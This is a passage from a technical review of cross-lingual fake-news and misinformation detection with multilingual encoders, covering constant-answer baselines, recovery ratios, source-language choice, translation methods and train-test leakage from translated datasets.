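Panda and Levitan's main detector is a multitask model, in which one network predicts the answers to all seven questions. Multilingual BERT turns the tweet into a summary vector, which goes to seven linear layers, one for each question. Training adjusts the layers to reduce the sum of the seven penalties for wrong answers. If the predicted answer to the first question is "no", a final step blanks the answers to questions 2 to 5, following the annotators' rules, so a mistake on the first question can make those four answers wrong too.

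Panda and Levitan also tried adjusting BERT's parameters, but got better results overall by freezing them and training only the new layers. This departs from the usual fine-tuning and goes against Devlin and colleagues' warning about summary vectors straight from pretraining. Adjusting the whole encoder on a few hundred tweets may have led it to memorise them.

For comparison, they trained three other models on the same questions: English BERT, a small transformer with no pretraining, and logistic regression. The last two learned only from the labelled tweets. Logistic regression was the simplest of the three; it adds up one vector per word and ignores word order.

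### Adding target-language tweets

The table shows F1 scores on the development sets for multilingual BERT with English as the source language. For the few-shot rows, Panda and Levitan added randomly chosen target-language tweets to all the English ones.

| Training tweets | Bulgarian | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| English only (zero-shot) | 0.810 | 0.672 |
| English + 50 in the target language | 0.819 | 0.775 |
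| English + 100 | 0.823 | 0.824 |
| English + 150 | 0.821 | 0.791 |
| English + 200 | 0.825 | – |
| English + all in the target language | 0.834 | 0.787 |
| Target language only | 0.843 | 0.738 |

The recovery ratio is the F1 of a model trained on another language divided by the F1 of one trained on the target language. It is 0.96 for Bulgarian and 0.91 for Arabic, and Panda and Levitan call the zero-shot scores impressive. Fifty Arabic tweets add 10 of the 15 points between the lowest and highest Arabic scores. These results are only weak evidence that English labels are nearly as good as local ones, or that a few local labels help much, because the Bulgarian scores are hard to distinguish from those of a model that always gives the same answer and the Arabic scores probably come from only 20 tweets.

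### What a constant answer scores in Bulgarian

The shared task's official measure was the average of seven weighted F1 scores, one per question. Panda and Levitan do not say how they averaged their development scores, but presumably they did the same. They give the number of tweets with each answer, so the constant-answer formula from the first section gives a baseline for each question.

| Question | Bulgarian tweets with "yes" | With "no" | Constant-answer weighted F1 |
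|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Verifiable claim | 315 | 35 | 0.85 |
| 2. Appears false | 5 | 316 | 0.98 |
| 3. Of public interest | 308 | 12 | 0.94 |
| 4. Harmful to anyone | 25 | 288 | 0.88 |
| 5. Needs a fact-checker | 62 | 254 | 0.72 |
| 6. Harmful to society | 62 | 288 | 0.74 |
| 7. Needs official attention | 69 | 275 | 0.71 |
| Average | | | 0.83 |

Always giving the same answer scores 0.83, which is higher than zero-shot transfer (0.810) and about the same as training on English plus all 3,000 Bulgarian tweets. Its recovery ratio would be 0.99.

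This calculation leaves out the blanks. The organisers must have left them out too, since their constant-answer baseline scored 1.000 for public interest in English, although many English test tweets had a blank there. If Panda and Levitan instead counted a blank as a third answer, the constant answer's score would drop to about 0.76 and zero-shot transfer would beat it.

The small transformer trained only on English tweets scored 0.804 in Bulgarian, and English BERT scored 0.803. When trained on Arabic tweets instead, they scored 0.805 and 0.803. The small transformer had no Bulgarian text in its training data and could recognise little in the Bulgarian tweets beyond hashtags, numerals and emojis. Each model probably gave nearly the same set of answers to every tweet, yet multilingual BERT, at 0.810, was less than a point better. Whatever the scoring method, very little of the Bulgarian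 zero-shot score can come from understanding Bulgarian.

Adding Bulgarian labels had a small effect at most. If F1 behaves roughly like accuracy, chance can move a score near 0.82 on 350 tweets by about four points in either direction:

1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 350) = 0.04

The Bulgarian scores all fall between 0.810 and 0.843. The detectors were tested on the same tweets, which makes comparisons between them somewhat more precise, so the slow rise across this range may be real. But only five of the 350 tweets appeared false to the annotators, far too few to show whether any of these detectors can find false information in Bulgarian.

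### Twenty Arabic tweets

The first Arabic release had a development set of 20 tweets, which Panda and Levitan seem to have used for their transfer scores. They also report that multilingual BERT, trained on the same 198 Arabic tweets but evaluated on the larger development set of 520, scored 0.556 instead of 0.738. This 18-point drop from changing the test tweets is larger than any difference between scores in the Arabic column.

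When accuracy on a question is measured on 20 tweets, a single mistake lowers it by about five points, and the margin of error is roughly 19 points in either direction. The rise to 0.824 with 100 Arabic tweets and the fall to 0.791 with 150 could therefore be due to chance. Training on English plus 100 Arabic tweets scores almost nine points higher in the table than training on all the Arabic tweets alone, but this gap is also too small to conclude that it works better.

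Panda and Levitan tried nine combinations of three sizes for the new layers and three learning rates, and stopped training when the development score no longer improved. They do not say which language's development tweets they used for these choices. If they used the target language's, the test was not fully zero-shot, and picking the best of several runs on only 20 tweets would inflate the score.

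The jump after the first 50 Arabic tweets is more believable than the later ups and downs because it appeared for all four models, with both English and Bulgarian as the source language. The eight increases ranged from 3 to 31 points. Logistic regression gained the most, from 0.422 to 0.727 with English as the source. It cannot match an English word with its Arabic translation, so the gain must have come from the Arabic tweets. Fifty tweets are enough to learn the most common answer to each question in Arabic, and perhaps a few informative words. Multilingual BERT gained 10 points from the same number of tweets, and some of that gain may have the same cause. Training on 50 Arabic tweets without the English ones would show how much the English labels contributed, but the smallest Arabic-only training set in the paper has 198 tweets.

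Comparing models trained without any target-language labels gives better evidence for transfer. Panda and Levitan also tested on English, with Bulgarian or Arabic as the source language.

| Source → target | Small transformer | English BERT | Multilingual BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → Arabic | 0.585 | 0.599 | 0.672 |
| Bulgarian → Arabic | 0.615 | 0.558 | 0.638 |
| Bulgarian → English | 0.569 | 0.488 | 0.685 |
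| Arabic → English | 0.517 | 0.594 | 0.683 |

Multilingual BERT did best in all four pairings, by 2 to 12 points. Its score of 0.685 on the English development set is also a modest improvement on the roughly 0.61 that a constant answer would score. This suggests that pretraining on many languages helped something transfer between them. But the four comparisons involve only 73 different tweets, and an average over seven questions cannot show whether the detector learned anything about falsehood.

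### The false-information question

For the official test, Panda and Levitan submitted detectors trained on the target language, and these came second in Bulgarian and Arabic. Shaar and colleagues report a separate score for each question, including the one about false information.

| Language | Constant answer | Panda and Levitan | Best team on this question |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.927 | 0.822 | 0.927 |
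| Bulgarian | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.955 |
| Arabic | 0.786 | 0.729 | 0.821 |

Panda and Levitan's detectors scored below the constant answer in all three languages, even though they were trained on labels in the language being tested. No team beat the constant answer in English, and only one did in each of the other languages. Averaged over all seven questions, however, their Bulgarian detector scored 0.817, compared with 0.792 for the constant answer. Most of that lead came from recognising verifiable claims, tweets worth fact-checking and tweets that called for official attention.

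The detectors may still have learned something about false information. When false tweets are rare, a detector that finds some of them but also raises false alarms can have a lower weighted F1 than one that always answers "no", and still be more useful.

### Uyangodage and colleagues' detectors

The entry by Uyangodage, Ranasinghe and Hettiarachchi (2021), in *Transformers to Fight the COVID-19 Infodemic*, shows how large that loss can be. Their models tended to predict only the most common answer, so they discarded tweets with that answer until both answers were equally frequent. They then trained a separate model for each question. For public interest in Bulgarian, only 55 training tweets had the answer "no", so balancing left 110 tweets, 88 for training and 22 for validation. The model scored 0.419 on the test, against 0.986 for the constant answer. Over all questions in Bulgarian, their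 multilingual BERT scored 0.578, far below the constant answer's 0.792. Their models pretrained on a single language beat the constant answer in English (0.864 against 0.830) and Arabic (0.707 against 0.663).

On the Bulgarian development set, they report an F1 of 0.098 for false information. They call it macro F1, but it is more likely the F1 of the "yes" class alone, since even a detector that always answered "no" would have a macro F1 of about 0.5. A detector would get 0.098 if, for example, it found all five tweets that appeared false and wrongly flagged 92 others.

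In a second paper, *Can Multilingual Transformers Fight the COVID-19 Infodemic?*, Uyangodage, Ranasinghe and Hettiarachchi (2021) trained one multilingual BERT on the pooled training tweets of all three languages. They describe the task as false information detection but used only the first question, whether a tweet contains a verifiable claim.

| Test language | Trained on that language | Trained on all three | Constant answer |
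|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.819 | 0.842 | 0.612 |
| Bulgarian | 0.647 | 0.956 | 0.876 |
| Arabic | 0.852 | 0.802 | 0.152 |

The organisers' Arabic baseline scores so low because it gives every tweet the most common label in the training data. About 76% of the Arabic training tweets contain a verifiable claim, but the baseline's score implies that only about 32% of the test tweets do. The proportion of tweets in each class can therefore differ as much within a language as between languages.

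In Bulgarian, the pooled detector scored 31 points higher than the one trained only on Bulgarian, but the additional English and Arabic tweets may not explain the gap. Both detectors used multilingual BERT, and the Bulgarian-only one did much worse than a constant answer, which suggests that something went wrong in training. Panda and Levitan reached 0.937 on the same question with Bulgarian labels alone. The pooled detector scored two points higher than that, which is within the margin of error for 357 tweets. On a second dataset, where the task is to rank tweets by how much they deserve fact-checking, pooling improved results slightly in four languages out of five, by 0.4 to 1.4 points. Uyangodage and colleagues leave zero-shot and few-shot transfer to future work, so their results cannot confirm or contradict Panda and Levitan's.

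### What 100 labels cost

Alam and colleagues report that annotating tweets on their website took half as long as in a spreadsheet, but they do not say how long each tweet took. Chen and colleagues timed twelve people coding tweets for another project. Each tweet took an average of 22 seconds using the text alone and 27 seconds with multimodal labelling. At 27 seconds per tweet, one person would code 100 tweets in 45 minutes.

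The COVID-19 tweets would take longer to annotate. Alam and colleagues set their website to require five annotators per tweet, which brings the total to almost 4 hours at 27 seconds per tweet, or about 26 hours if each of the seven questions took that long. The true figure is probably in between, because later questions go faster once the annotator has read the tweet. Neither figure includes the time annotators spent meeting to discuss their disagreements in the pilot.

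Even 26 hours is little time compared with what it takes to collect thousands of labels. But the number of deceptive examples annotators find in that time depends on how rare they are. In the Arabic pilot, 42 of 218 tweets appeared false, so 100 random tweets would include about 19 such examples. In the Bulgarian training data, 64 of 3,000 did, so 100 random tweets would include about two. To find 50 Bulgarian examples by random sampling, annotators would have to read more than 2,300 tweets, which would take one person nearly 18 hours at 27 seconds per tweet.

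## Five languages tested in every pairing

A team building a detector for a language without labelled data must choose another language to train it on. English is the usual choice, but another language might transfer better. Ozcelik and colleagues trained detectors on social media posts in English, Chinese, Arabic, Turkish or Polish and tested each detector in all five languages.

They fine-tuned mBERT, XLM-R and mDeBERTa for ten passes through the training data, using only posts labelled true or false. The table shows each encoder's weighted F1 when the training and test posts were in the same language, averaged over five splits of the data.

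| Language | Subjects | Training posts | Labelled false | mBERT | XLM-R | mDeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Ukraine war, COVID-19, refugees and others | 1,957 | 71% | 0.879 | 0.758 | 0.882 |
| Turkish | Ukraine war, COVID-19, refugees and others | 1,912 | 72% | 0.894 | 0.885 | 0.901 |
| Chinese | COVID-19 | 1,684 | 16% | 0.991 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Arabic | COVID-19 | 1,929 | 83% | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
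| Polish | COVID-19 | 461 | 18% | 0.771 | 0.794 | 0.787 |

Ozcelik and colleagues suggest that biased patterns in the Chinese and Arabic datasets, where scores were near-perfect, may make misinformation easier to detect. A detector that relies on such patterns would lose its advantage on datasets without them.

To measure transfer, they use the recovery ratio, which the previous section applied to the COVID-19 tweets. For example, mBERT scored 0.519 in English after training on Chinese posts and 0.879 after training on English ones:

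recovery ratio = 0.519 / 0.879 = 0.59

Chinese labels therefore recovered 59% of the score that English labels gave.

### Twenty pairings and a constant answer

Each cell below gives the recovery ratios for mBERT, XLM-R and mDeBERTa, in that order and in per cent.

| Trained on | English | Chinese | Arabic | Turkish | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 13 / 16 / 55 | 17 / 9 / 39 | 82 / 80 / 90 | 38 / 23 / 49 |
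| Chinese | 59 / 77 / 67 | – | 20 / 7 / 12 | 59 / 68 / 68 | 48 / 15 / 20 |
| Arabic | 25 / 25 / 31 | 75 / 79 / 82 | – | 42 / 30 / 41 | 95 / 92 / 93 |
| Turkish | 80 / 95 / 90 | 68 / 46 / 70 | 24 / 10 / 38 | – | 40 / 36 / 59 |
| Polish | 40 / 49 / 38 | 80 / 78 / 81 | 77 / 77 / 86 | 43 / 43 / 39 | – |
| *Constant answer* | 65 / 76 / 65 | 77 / 77 / 77 | 76 / 76 / 76 | 68 / 68 / 67 | 96 / 93 / 94 |

The last row is not in the paper. It shows each language's constant-answer score, calculated from the paper's class counts, divided by the same-language scores in the previous table.

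Ozcelik and colleagues single out English to Turkish (80 to 90%), Turkish to English (80 to 95%) and Arabic to Polish (92 to 95%) as successes. English did badly as a source for the other languages, with 9 to 39% in Arabic. They conclude that sharing a subject matters more than whether the languages are related, and that any language can serve as the source if its posts are about similar topics.

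Arabic to Polish has the highest ratios in the table, yet all three encoders did about one point worse than a program that labels every Polish post true. Even detectors trained on Polish posts beat that program by only three to six points of F1, so almost any score close to the program's looks like an excellent recovery in Polish.

Only seven of the 60 transfer scores exceed the constant answer by more than six points. Six of these are between English and Turkish. The seventh is mDeBERTa's 86% in Arabic after training on Polish, ten points above the constant answer. Something useful seems to have transferred from Polish to Arabic in that case, but mBERT and XLM-R gained only one point from the same training posts.

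As with the COVID-19 tweets, a detector may have learned something even if its weighted F1 is below the score for always giving the same answer. Separate scores for true and false posts would show whether the Arabic-trained detectors found any of the false posts in Polish.

### What the Arabic-trained detectors may have been doing

The Arabic-trained detectors scored above 90% in Polish, so they must have called most Polish posts true. They can't have been repeating the most common label in their training data, which is "false", because a detector that always answered "false" would recover only 7% in Polish.

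The same tendency would explain much of what they did in the other languages. If a detector ignored the text and answered "true" for nine posts in ten, chosen at random, the class counts would roughly determine its score.

| Test language | Arabic-trained detectors | "True" for nine in ten at random |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | 92–95% | 91–94% |
| Chinese | 75–82% | 75% |
| Turkish | 30–42% | 27–28% |
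| English | 25–31% | 29–34% |

A detector that answered "true" for every post would succeed and fail on the same languages, though the match is loose for Turkish. Most Polish and Chinese posts are true, and most Turkish and English ones are false. This explanation is a guess, because Ozcelik and colleagues don't report how often the detectors gave each answer. False posts in the Arabic dataset might share some conspicuous feature. A detector that learned to look for that feature would answer "true" whenever it was missing, as it would be in nearly every Polish or English post.

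Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, did count the detector's answers in a similar experiment, and found that almost all were the same. Haroon trained XLM-R on one Urdu fake-news dataset and tested it on another, so the language did not change. Half of the articles in the Notri-Fact dataset are real, but the detector trained on Ax-to-Grind, which has about 10,000 articles, called 13,350 of Notri-Fact's 13,388 articles fake. Training on Notri-Fact and testing on Ax-to-Grind gave an F1 of 0.771.

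Haroon blames article length. In Ax-to-Grind, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35, so a detector can do well by labelling long texts as fake. Such a detector would label every Notri-Fact article as fake, because articles there average 160 to 170 words whether they are real or fake. A detector trained on Notri-Fact could not use length, so it had to learn other differences between real and fake articles, some of which carried over to Ax-to-Grind.

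This explains the difference between the two directions, but Haroon's check gives it little support. When Haroon cut all Ax-to-Grind articles to 50 words and trained a new detector, its F1 on that dataset fell only from 0.929 to 0.922, so it evidently had other clues. Some of the length difference may also have survived the cut, since real articles were often shorter than 50 words. Testing the new detector on Notri-Fact would have been more informative, because if the original detector had relied on length, the new one should have done better there.

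Detectors transferred no better between two English news datasets in Haroon's tests. Accuracy was 50% in both directions, although each detector scored at least 98.8% on its own dataset. Every real article in one of the datasets comes from the news agency Reuters, so a detector could learn to recognise the agency's style rather than whether an article is true. Results like these make it risky to attribute any poor score in Ozcelik and colleagues' table to the distance between two languages.

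### English and Turkish

English and Turkish are the only pair for which all three encoders clearly beat the constant answer in both directions. The languages are unrelated and differ greatly in grammar, so the result is good evidence that multilingual encoders can transfer useful information between languages.

The recovery ratio overstates how much, because it gives credit for points that a constant answer would also earn. A stricter measure starts from the constant answer:

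share of the gain recovered = (transfer F1 − constant F1) / (same-language F1 − constant F1)

For mDeBERTa from English to Turkish, the transfer F1 is 0.90 × 0.901 = 0.811, which gives

(0.811 − 0.605) / (0.901 − 0.605) = 0.70

On Turkish text, English labels gave about 70% of the improvement over a constant answer that Turkish labels gave. Turkish labels did about as well on English text. For mBERT, the share was a little over 40% in both directions. The plain recovery ratios of 80% and 90% make the two encoders look much closer than these shares do.

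XLM-R has the highest recovery ratio from Turkish to English, 95%, but this figure is misleading for another reason. Its F1 for this transfer is only 0.72, lower than mDeBERTa's 0.79. The ratio is high because XLM-R did poorly when trained on English itself, probably because some training runs failed. If two of the five runs had always predicted "false" and the other three had scored 0.88, as the other encoders did, the averages would have been 0.72 for precision, 0.81 for recall and 0.76 for F1, close to the 0.724, 0.806 and 0.758 that the paper reports. With a same-language score of 0.88, the recovery ratio would be 82%.

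Both datasets come from MiDe-22, a collection Ozcelik helped to build. They cover the same subjects and contain almost the same proportion of false posts. Any of these similarities could explain why this pair did so much better than the rest. The same rumours may also appear in both datasets. Removing Turkish test posts that repeat a claim from the English training posts would show how much of the score depends on repeated claims.

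### Shared subjects or related languages?

The Chinese, Arabic and Polish datasets are all about COVID-19, but this shared subject is not enough to make detectors trained on one work on the others. In Ozcelik and colleagues' table, the ratios are only 7 to 20% from Chinese to Arabic, although they write that the two languages transfer well in both directions. From Chinese to Polish, the ratios are 15 to 48%. The other four pairings have ratios of 75 to 95%, but only mDeBERTa's score from Polish to Arabic is more than about five points above the score from always giving the same answer.

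The evidence that subject affects performance therefore comes mostly from English and Turkish, where much else was the same. The failures also give it some support. English-trained detectors must have called most Arabic posts true, because 83% of those posts are false and a detector that answered "false" more than half the time could not have scored so low. The detectors rarely found in the Arabic posts any signs of falsehood they had learned from English posts about wars, refugees and COVID-19. Possible reasons include the difference in subject and differences in how the two projects chose and labelled their posts.

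The evidence that transfer is no better between related languages is also weak. English and Polish are the only two of the five languages from the same family, Indo-European, and they belong to different branches of it. They transferred badly in both directions, with ratios of 23 to 49%. But 71% of the English training posts are false, compared with only 18% of the Polish ones, and the subjects only partly overlap, so transfer could have been poor even if both datasets had been in English. Arabic and Turkish share many borrowed words, but this did not help either. Ozcelik and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison would need posts on the same subject and from the same period in every language.

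*One True Pairing*, a study of fake news detection across language pairs, reached the opposite conclusion about related languages. Hartono, an Indonesian student, writes in a thesis that the researchers used mBERT and XLM-R to turn texts into vectors, then trained separate classifiers on those vectors. Transfer worked better between related languages with few labels than in pairs that included English or Spanish. The best pair, Urdu and Bengali, reached an F1 of 0.90.

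That score needs a baseline too. If the F1 is weighted, always predicting the majority label would score 0.90 on a test set where 93% of the articles have that label. Hartono gives no class proportions and calls the result zero-shot in one place and few-shot in another, so it is unclear whether the detector saw any labelled articles in the target language. Even with a sound baseline, the comparison would not isolate the effect of kinship between languages. News in Urdu and Bengali may share subjects, since both are spoken in South Asia. They also use different scripts, so they would share few of the encoder's word pieces apart from numerals and foreign names.

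*No Rumours Please! A Multi-Indic-Lingual Approach for COVID Fake-Tweet Detection* (2020) makes a similar case for Hindi and Bengali, which are also related. Adding training tweets in several Indian languages improved the detector, which the team attributes to similar sentence structure. Without labelled tweets in the language being tested, accuracy was about 81% in Hindi and 78% in Bengali. But all the tweets were about COVID-19, so the shared subject may also have helped. A comparison with a less closely related language, using the same subject and labelling rules, would help separate the effects of subject and grammar.

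In *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2026) offer a broader test of language relatedness, though on a different task. They trained models to label each sentence in a research abstract as background, objective, method, result or conclusion. They tested four models on all 81 pairings of training and test language among nine languages, including same-language pairs. For each pair, they compared the languages' grammar, sounds, geography and family to measure how related or similar they were.

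This measure did not consistently predict which languages would transfer well. Similarity in how abstracts were organised was a weak but more consistent predictor. After Yamauchi and Katsurai accounted for how well a model did in its own source language, the best predictor was how similar the two languages were in their proportions of each label. They warn that these proportions may partly reflect the databases and academic fields the abstracts came from.

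Similar proportions of false training posts could help explain the success of English (71%) and Turkish (72%). But Chinese (16%) and Polish (18%) also have similar proportions, yet Polish-trained detectors only just beat the constant answer in Chinese, and Chinese-trained detectors did far worse than it in Polish.

Transfer of sentence labels also differed by direction. One model had a macro F1 of 0.642 from Japanese to Chinese but only 0.451 from Chinese to Japanese. No measure of distance between two languages can explain this gap, because the distance is the same in both directions. Yamauchi and Katsurai found that languages in which a model did well on its own test data tended to be better sources. Choosing sources this way would not have worked for Ozcelik and colleagues' posts, because detectors scored over 99% in Chinese and Arabic, but those were not the best languages to train on.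 A high score helps to identify a good source only if it reflects patterns that also exist outside the detector's own dataset.

### Ranking source languages without labels

With no labels in the target language, nobody can calculate a recovery ratio before choosing a source. Several teams have therefore tried to rank possible sources from unlabelled text. Ebrahimi, Wiemerslage and von der Wense (2025), in *Model-Based Ranking of Source Languages for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer*, propose a method called NN-Rank, which uses the encoder's own vectors:

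1. The encoder reads unlabelled text in the target language and in every possible source language, and produces a vector for each subword token.
2. For each target-language token, the program finds the five source-language tokens with the closest vectors.
3. It counts how many of these neighbours come from each source dataset and ranks the datasets by that count.

An older method, LangRank, relies on shared words and on features such as word order, geography and language family. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared LangRank with NN-Rank on tagging parts of speech and on finding names in text, with 51 possible source languages. In the hardest setting, they trained mBERT separately on each method's five top-ranked sources and averaged the results. For parts of speech, accuracy was 73.4% with NN-Rank's choices and 58.7% with LangRank's. The difference was much smaller for names, where the F1 scores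 were 59.6% with NN-Rank and 57.1% with LangRank.

With as few as 25 unlabelled examples in the target language, the method's rankings were 92.8% as good as with all the available text. The method works less well for languages that the encoder represents poorly, which is a problem for languages with little pretraining text. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that such languages will probably get poor results from any source.

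These gains may not carry over to deceptive text. Whether a word is a noun depends largely on grammar and its neighbours, so similar vectors are a good sign that labels will transfer. But two posts about vaccines can have very similar vectors even when one is true and the other false. NN-Rank would probably favour sources on the same subject, as Ozcelik and colleagues recommend, but it doesn't use the labels, so it could not detect that every fake article in a dataset was long or that every real one came from Reuters. Panda and Levitan's distance between average vectors has the same limitation.

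Haroon's count of answers is a quick check on whichever source a team chooses, and it needs no labels either. A team can run the finished detector on a few hundred unlabelled target-language posts and count how often its answer is "false". If that happens for 99.7% of them, as in Urdu, something has almost certainly gone wrong. A more balanced set of answers is less informative, because a detector can classify half the posts as false and still be wrong about which ones are.

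## Translating the training data or the text to be judged

In zero-shot transfer, the encoder alone has to connect the source and target languages. Machine translation can make that connection instead, by translating either the training data (translate-train) or the text to be judged (translate-test).

### One post, two routes

Suppose a fact-checker has labelled this invented English post false:

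*Rumour has it Dr Rose Baker may have cured diabetes with garlic. Big Pharma must be over the moon!!*

A team wants to use this post and thousands like it to build a detector for Swahili. With translate-train, it would proceed as follows:

1. A translation program turns every English training post into Swahili, and each translation keeps the label of its original.
2. The team fine-tunes a multilingual encoder on the translations, often together with the English originals.
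3. The detector classifies real Swahili posts directly.

With translate-test, translation comes last:

1. The team fine-tunes an encoder on the English originals.
2. When a Swahili post comes in, the program translates it into English.
3. The detector classifies the translation.

Translate-train requires translation only once, while translate-test requires it for every new post but works with an English-only encoder. *Cross-lingual COVID-19 Fake News Detection* (2021) includes detectors of this second kind, trained on English news from three datasets and tested on Chinese news translated into English.

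Both methods can lose details. The table shows what a poor translation of the garlic post might contain, put back into English.

| Feature | Original | Translation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | may have cured | has cured | The claim becomes stronger |
| Idiom | over the moon | above the moon | The phrase makes no sense |
| Sarcasm | Big Pharma must be… | The drug companies will surely be… | A jibe becomes a prediction |
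| Name | Dr Rose Baker | the doctor of the pink baker | Nobody can look her up |
| Style | two exclamation marks | a full stop | The excited tone disappears |

A detector that sees only the post has to rely on its wording or on having seen the claim before. If false posts contain more sarcasm and exclamation marks than true ones, a translation that removes both makes the two groups harder to tell apart. A detector that compares the claim with evidence depends less on style, because garlic does not cure diabetes however the claim is worded. But the translation still has to preserve the facts of the claim. Dropping "may" changes the claim's meaning, and if a name is garbled, a search may not find the right evidence.

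Translation can also add cues that were not in the original text. Spanish writers usually omit the word for "I", and a program that translates into English has to add it. A detector that treats few uses of "I" as a sign of lying would then be counting pronouns that the program added.

### Multilingual encoders against translation

*Multilingual Fake News Detection* (Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2024) compares translation with multilingual models built on mBERT, XLM-R and LASER. LASER is an encoder that Facebook trained on translated sentence pairs, so a sentence and its translation get similar vectors. Its two datasets contain news in English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Italian, Hindi, Indonesian, Swahili and Vietnamese.

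The multilingual models did better than the translation-based methods, and mBERT and XLM-R performed robustly across languages. Training on several languages at once also worked well and showed potential for zero-shot transfer.

These results fit the idea that translation removes useful wording. However, mBERT and XLM-R were both pretrained on text in all nine languages. Chalehchaleh and colleagues use "low-resource" to mean a shortage of labelled fake news, the kind of scarcity that a multilingual encoder handles best.

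The comparison also depends on the labels used to train each method. Real examples in several languages contain information that translated English examples can't supply. *Lost in Translation, Found in Spans* (2023) measures this advantage on the related task of marking the part of a social media post that makes a claim. Averaged over five target languages, training on real posts in several languages at once scored 1.19 points of F1 above translate-train and 2.13 points above zero-shot transfer from English.

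Translate-train beat zero-shot transfer in all five languages with mBERT and mDeBERTa, by an average of 2.92 points for mBERT. With XLM-R, zero-shot transfer was 0.64 points better. The labels in this task apply to particular words, so translate-train may do better when the task is to judge whole posts.

Other evidence on translation is mixed:

- *A study on cross-lingual fake news detection in English and Arabic*, a thesis from the University of New Brunswick, credits translation models with making detection more accurate.
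- In the CheckThat! 2022 shared task, teams had to classify German news articles using English training data. *PolyTruth* (2025), a study of disinformation detection in many languages, cites Schütz and colleagues, who fine-tuned XLM-R for it.
- Jaffer and Sayer (2025), in *Artificially Fluent*, sorted Swahili news into business, entertainment and sport. A Swahili BERT trained on Swahili labels made errors on 0.36% of the articles. An English BERT made errors on 1.47% of them after Google Translate had turned them into English.

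Jaffer and Sayer conclude that translation causes extra errors. But they trained the English model on BBC articles, so some errors may come from differences between the two news sources. The English model was still right 98.5% of the time, probably because translation preserves words about football or banks well, but it may not preserve signs of deception as reliably.

### Copies of one article in training and test

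Translation can also be used to make whole datasets. *TALLIP-FakeNews-Dataset* (De, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2021) contains fake and real news in English, Hindi, Indonesian, Swahili and Vietnamese. Its English articles come from a 2018 study by Pérez-Rosas and others. According to *MMCFND* (2024), a paper on fake news in Indian languages, De and colleagues translated 480 articles from one collection and 500 from another with Google Translate. If they translated every article into all four other languages, the dataset has 4,900 texts but only 980 different articles.

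*A Transformer-Based Approach to Multilingual Fake News Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2021) describes a detector based on mBERT. It reports high accuracy within and across subjects and calls the zero-shot results between languages encouraging. Those results could be misleading if translations of the same article appear in both the training and test data.

Suppose the English version of a fake article is in the training set and the Hindi version is in the test set. A multilingual encoder gives the two versions similar vectors. If the detector has memorised the English article as fake, it will probably label the Hindi one correctly too, even if it has learned nothing that would help with a new Hindi article.

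Whether this happens depends on when the team splits the data. If it divides the English articles into training and test sets first and then translates them, all versions of an article stay on the same side. If it translates first and then divides the texts at random, most versions get separated. With k languages and a share t of the texts in training, the chance that a test text has at least one translation in the training set is about

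1 − (1 − t)^(k − 1)

With 80% of the texts in training, the chance is 80% for two languages and 99.8% for five. Now imagine a detector that is right about 70% of new articles, but about 98% of articles whose translation it trained on. In the five-language case, its measured accuracy would be

0.998 × 0.98 + 0.002 × 0.70 = 0.98

The test would overstate its accuracy on new articles by 28 points.

De and colleagues provide separate training and test files for each language, plus a pooled version. In describing the dataset, they don't say whether all versions of an article are on the same side of the split. If they split each language separately, translations of the same article could be in both the training and test data, not only in the pooled version but also when a detector is trained on the English file and tested on the Hindi one. Anyone with the files could check by translating the test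 articles back into English and searching for them in the training data.

The question also affects Chalehchaleh and colleagues' comparison. Hindi, Indonesian, Swahili and Vietnamese are the four languages that De and colleagues added, so their dataset was probably one of the two used. If so, part of the comparison used texts that a program had translated from English. Such texts can't show how translation affects a Swahili writer's style, because no Swahili writer produced them.

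*A Novel Transformer-Based Deep Learning Pipeline for Multilingual Fake News Detection* (2024), a paper in a journal of high-school research, extended the same approach to 16 languages, using machine translation to create the dataset. It reports that mBERT, fine-tuned on all 16 together, reached 97% accuracy, and that detection was also accurate in languages left out of the training set.

It is unclear whether the split kept all translations of an article together. If it was random, almost every test article would have had a translation in the training set, and memorising articles could explain most of the 97%. To prevent this, the training set has to exclude the test articles in every language. Leaving out one language isn't enough, because the same articles could still be in the training set in other languages. The same caution applies to *Impact of Transformers on Multilingual Fake News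 Detection for Tamil and Malayalam* (2023), which also tests encoders on a translated dataset.

Even with a clean split, translated articles make an easier test than real ones. They contain only stories that first appeared in English, so a detector is never tested on a rumour that began in Swahili. Their wording also follows the English more closely than a local journalist's would.

Chalehchaleh and colleagues have since tried another way to get more training data, using a language model to write new articles. Their follow-up, *Addressing data scarcity in multilingual fake news detection* (2025), reports F1 gains of up to 7.7 points in some languages.

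### XFEVER: checking a claim against evidence

Translation has worked better where the detector can compare a claim with evidence. *XFEVER* (Chang, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi, 2023) builds on FEVER, an English dataset that pairs short claims with sentences from Wikipedia. The detector must decide whether the sentences support the claim, refute it or give too little information.

Chang and colleagues used DeepL to translate about 178,000 training pairs and 11,710 test pairs into Spanish, French, Indonesian, Japanese and Chinese. They kept FEVER's division into training and test data, so no test pair reappears in the training set in another language.

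For zero-shot transfer, they fine-tuned each encoder on the English pairs only. For translate-train, they mixed the English pairs with the translations into all five languages. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Always answering "refuted" would score 37.2%.

| Encoder | Training | English | Spanish | French | Indonesian | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English BERT | English only | 87.7 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 49.6 | 36.9 | 39.1 |
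| mBERT | English only | 87.9 | 83.7 | 84.3 | 82.6 | 72.4 | 82.1 |
| mBERT | Translate-train | 88.1 | 86.8 | 86.5 | 86.0 | 85.4 | 86.0 |
| XLM-R (large) | English only | 89.5 | 87.3 | 85.3 | 85.5 | 82.0 | 83.1 |
| XLM-R (large) | Translate-train | 89.7 | 88.7 | 88.4 | 88.4 | 88.1 | 88.0 |

Most of the benefit came from using a multilingual encoder. In Japanese, English BERT did no better than always giving the same answer, while mBERT reached 72.4% without any Japanese labels. Translate-train improved the scores in all five languages, by an average of 5.1 points for mBERT and 3.7 for XLM-R. The largest gain was 13 points, for mBERT in Japanese, where zero-shot transfer had worked worst.

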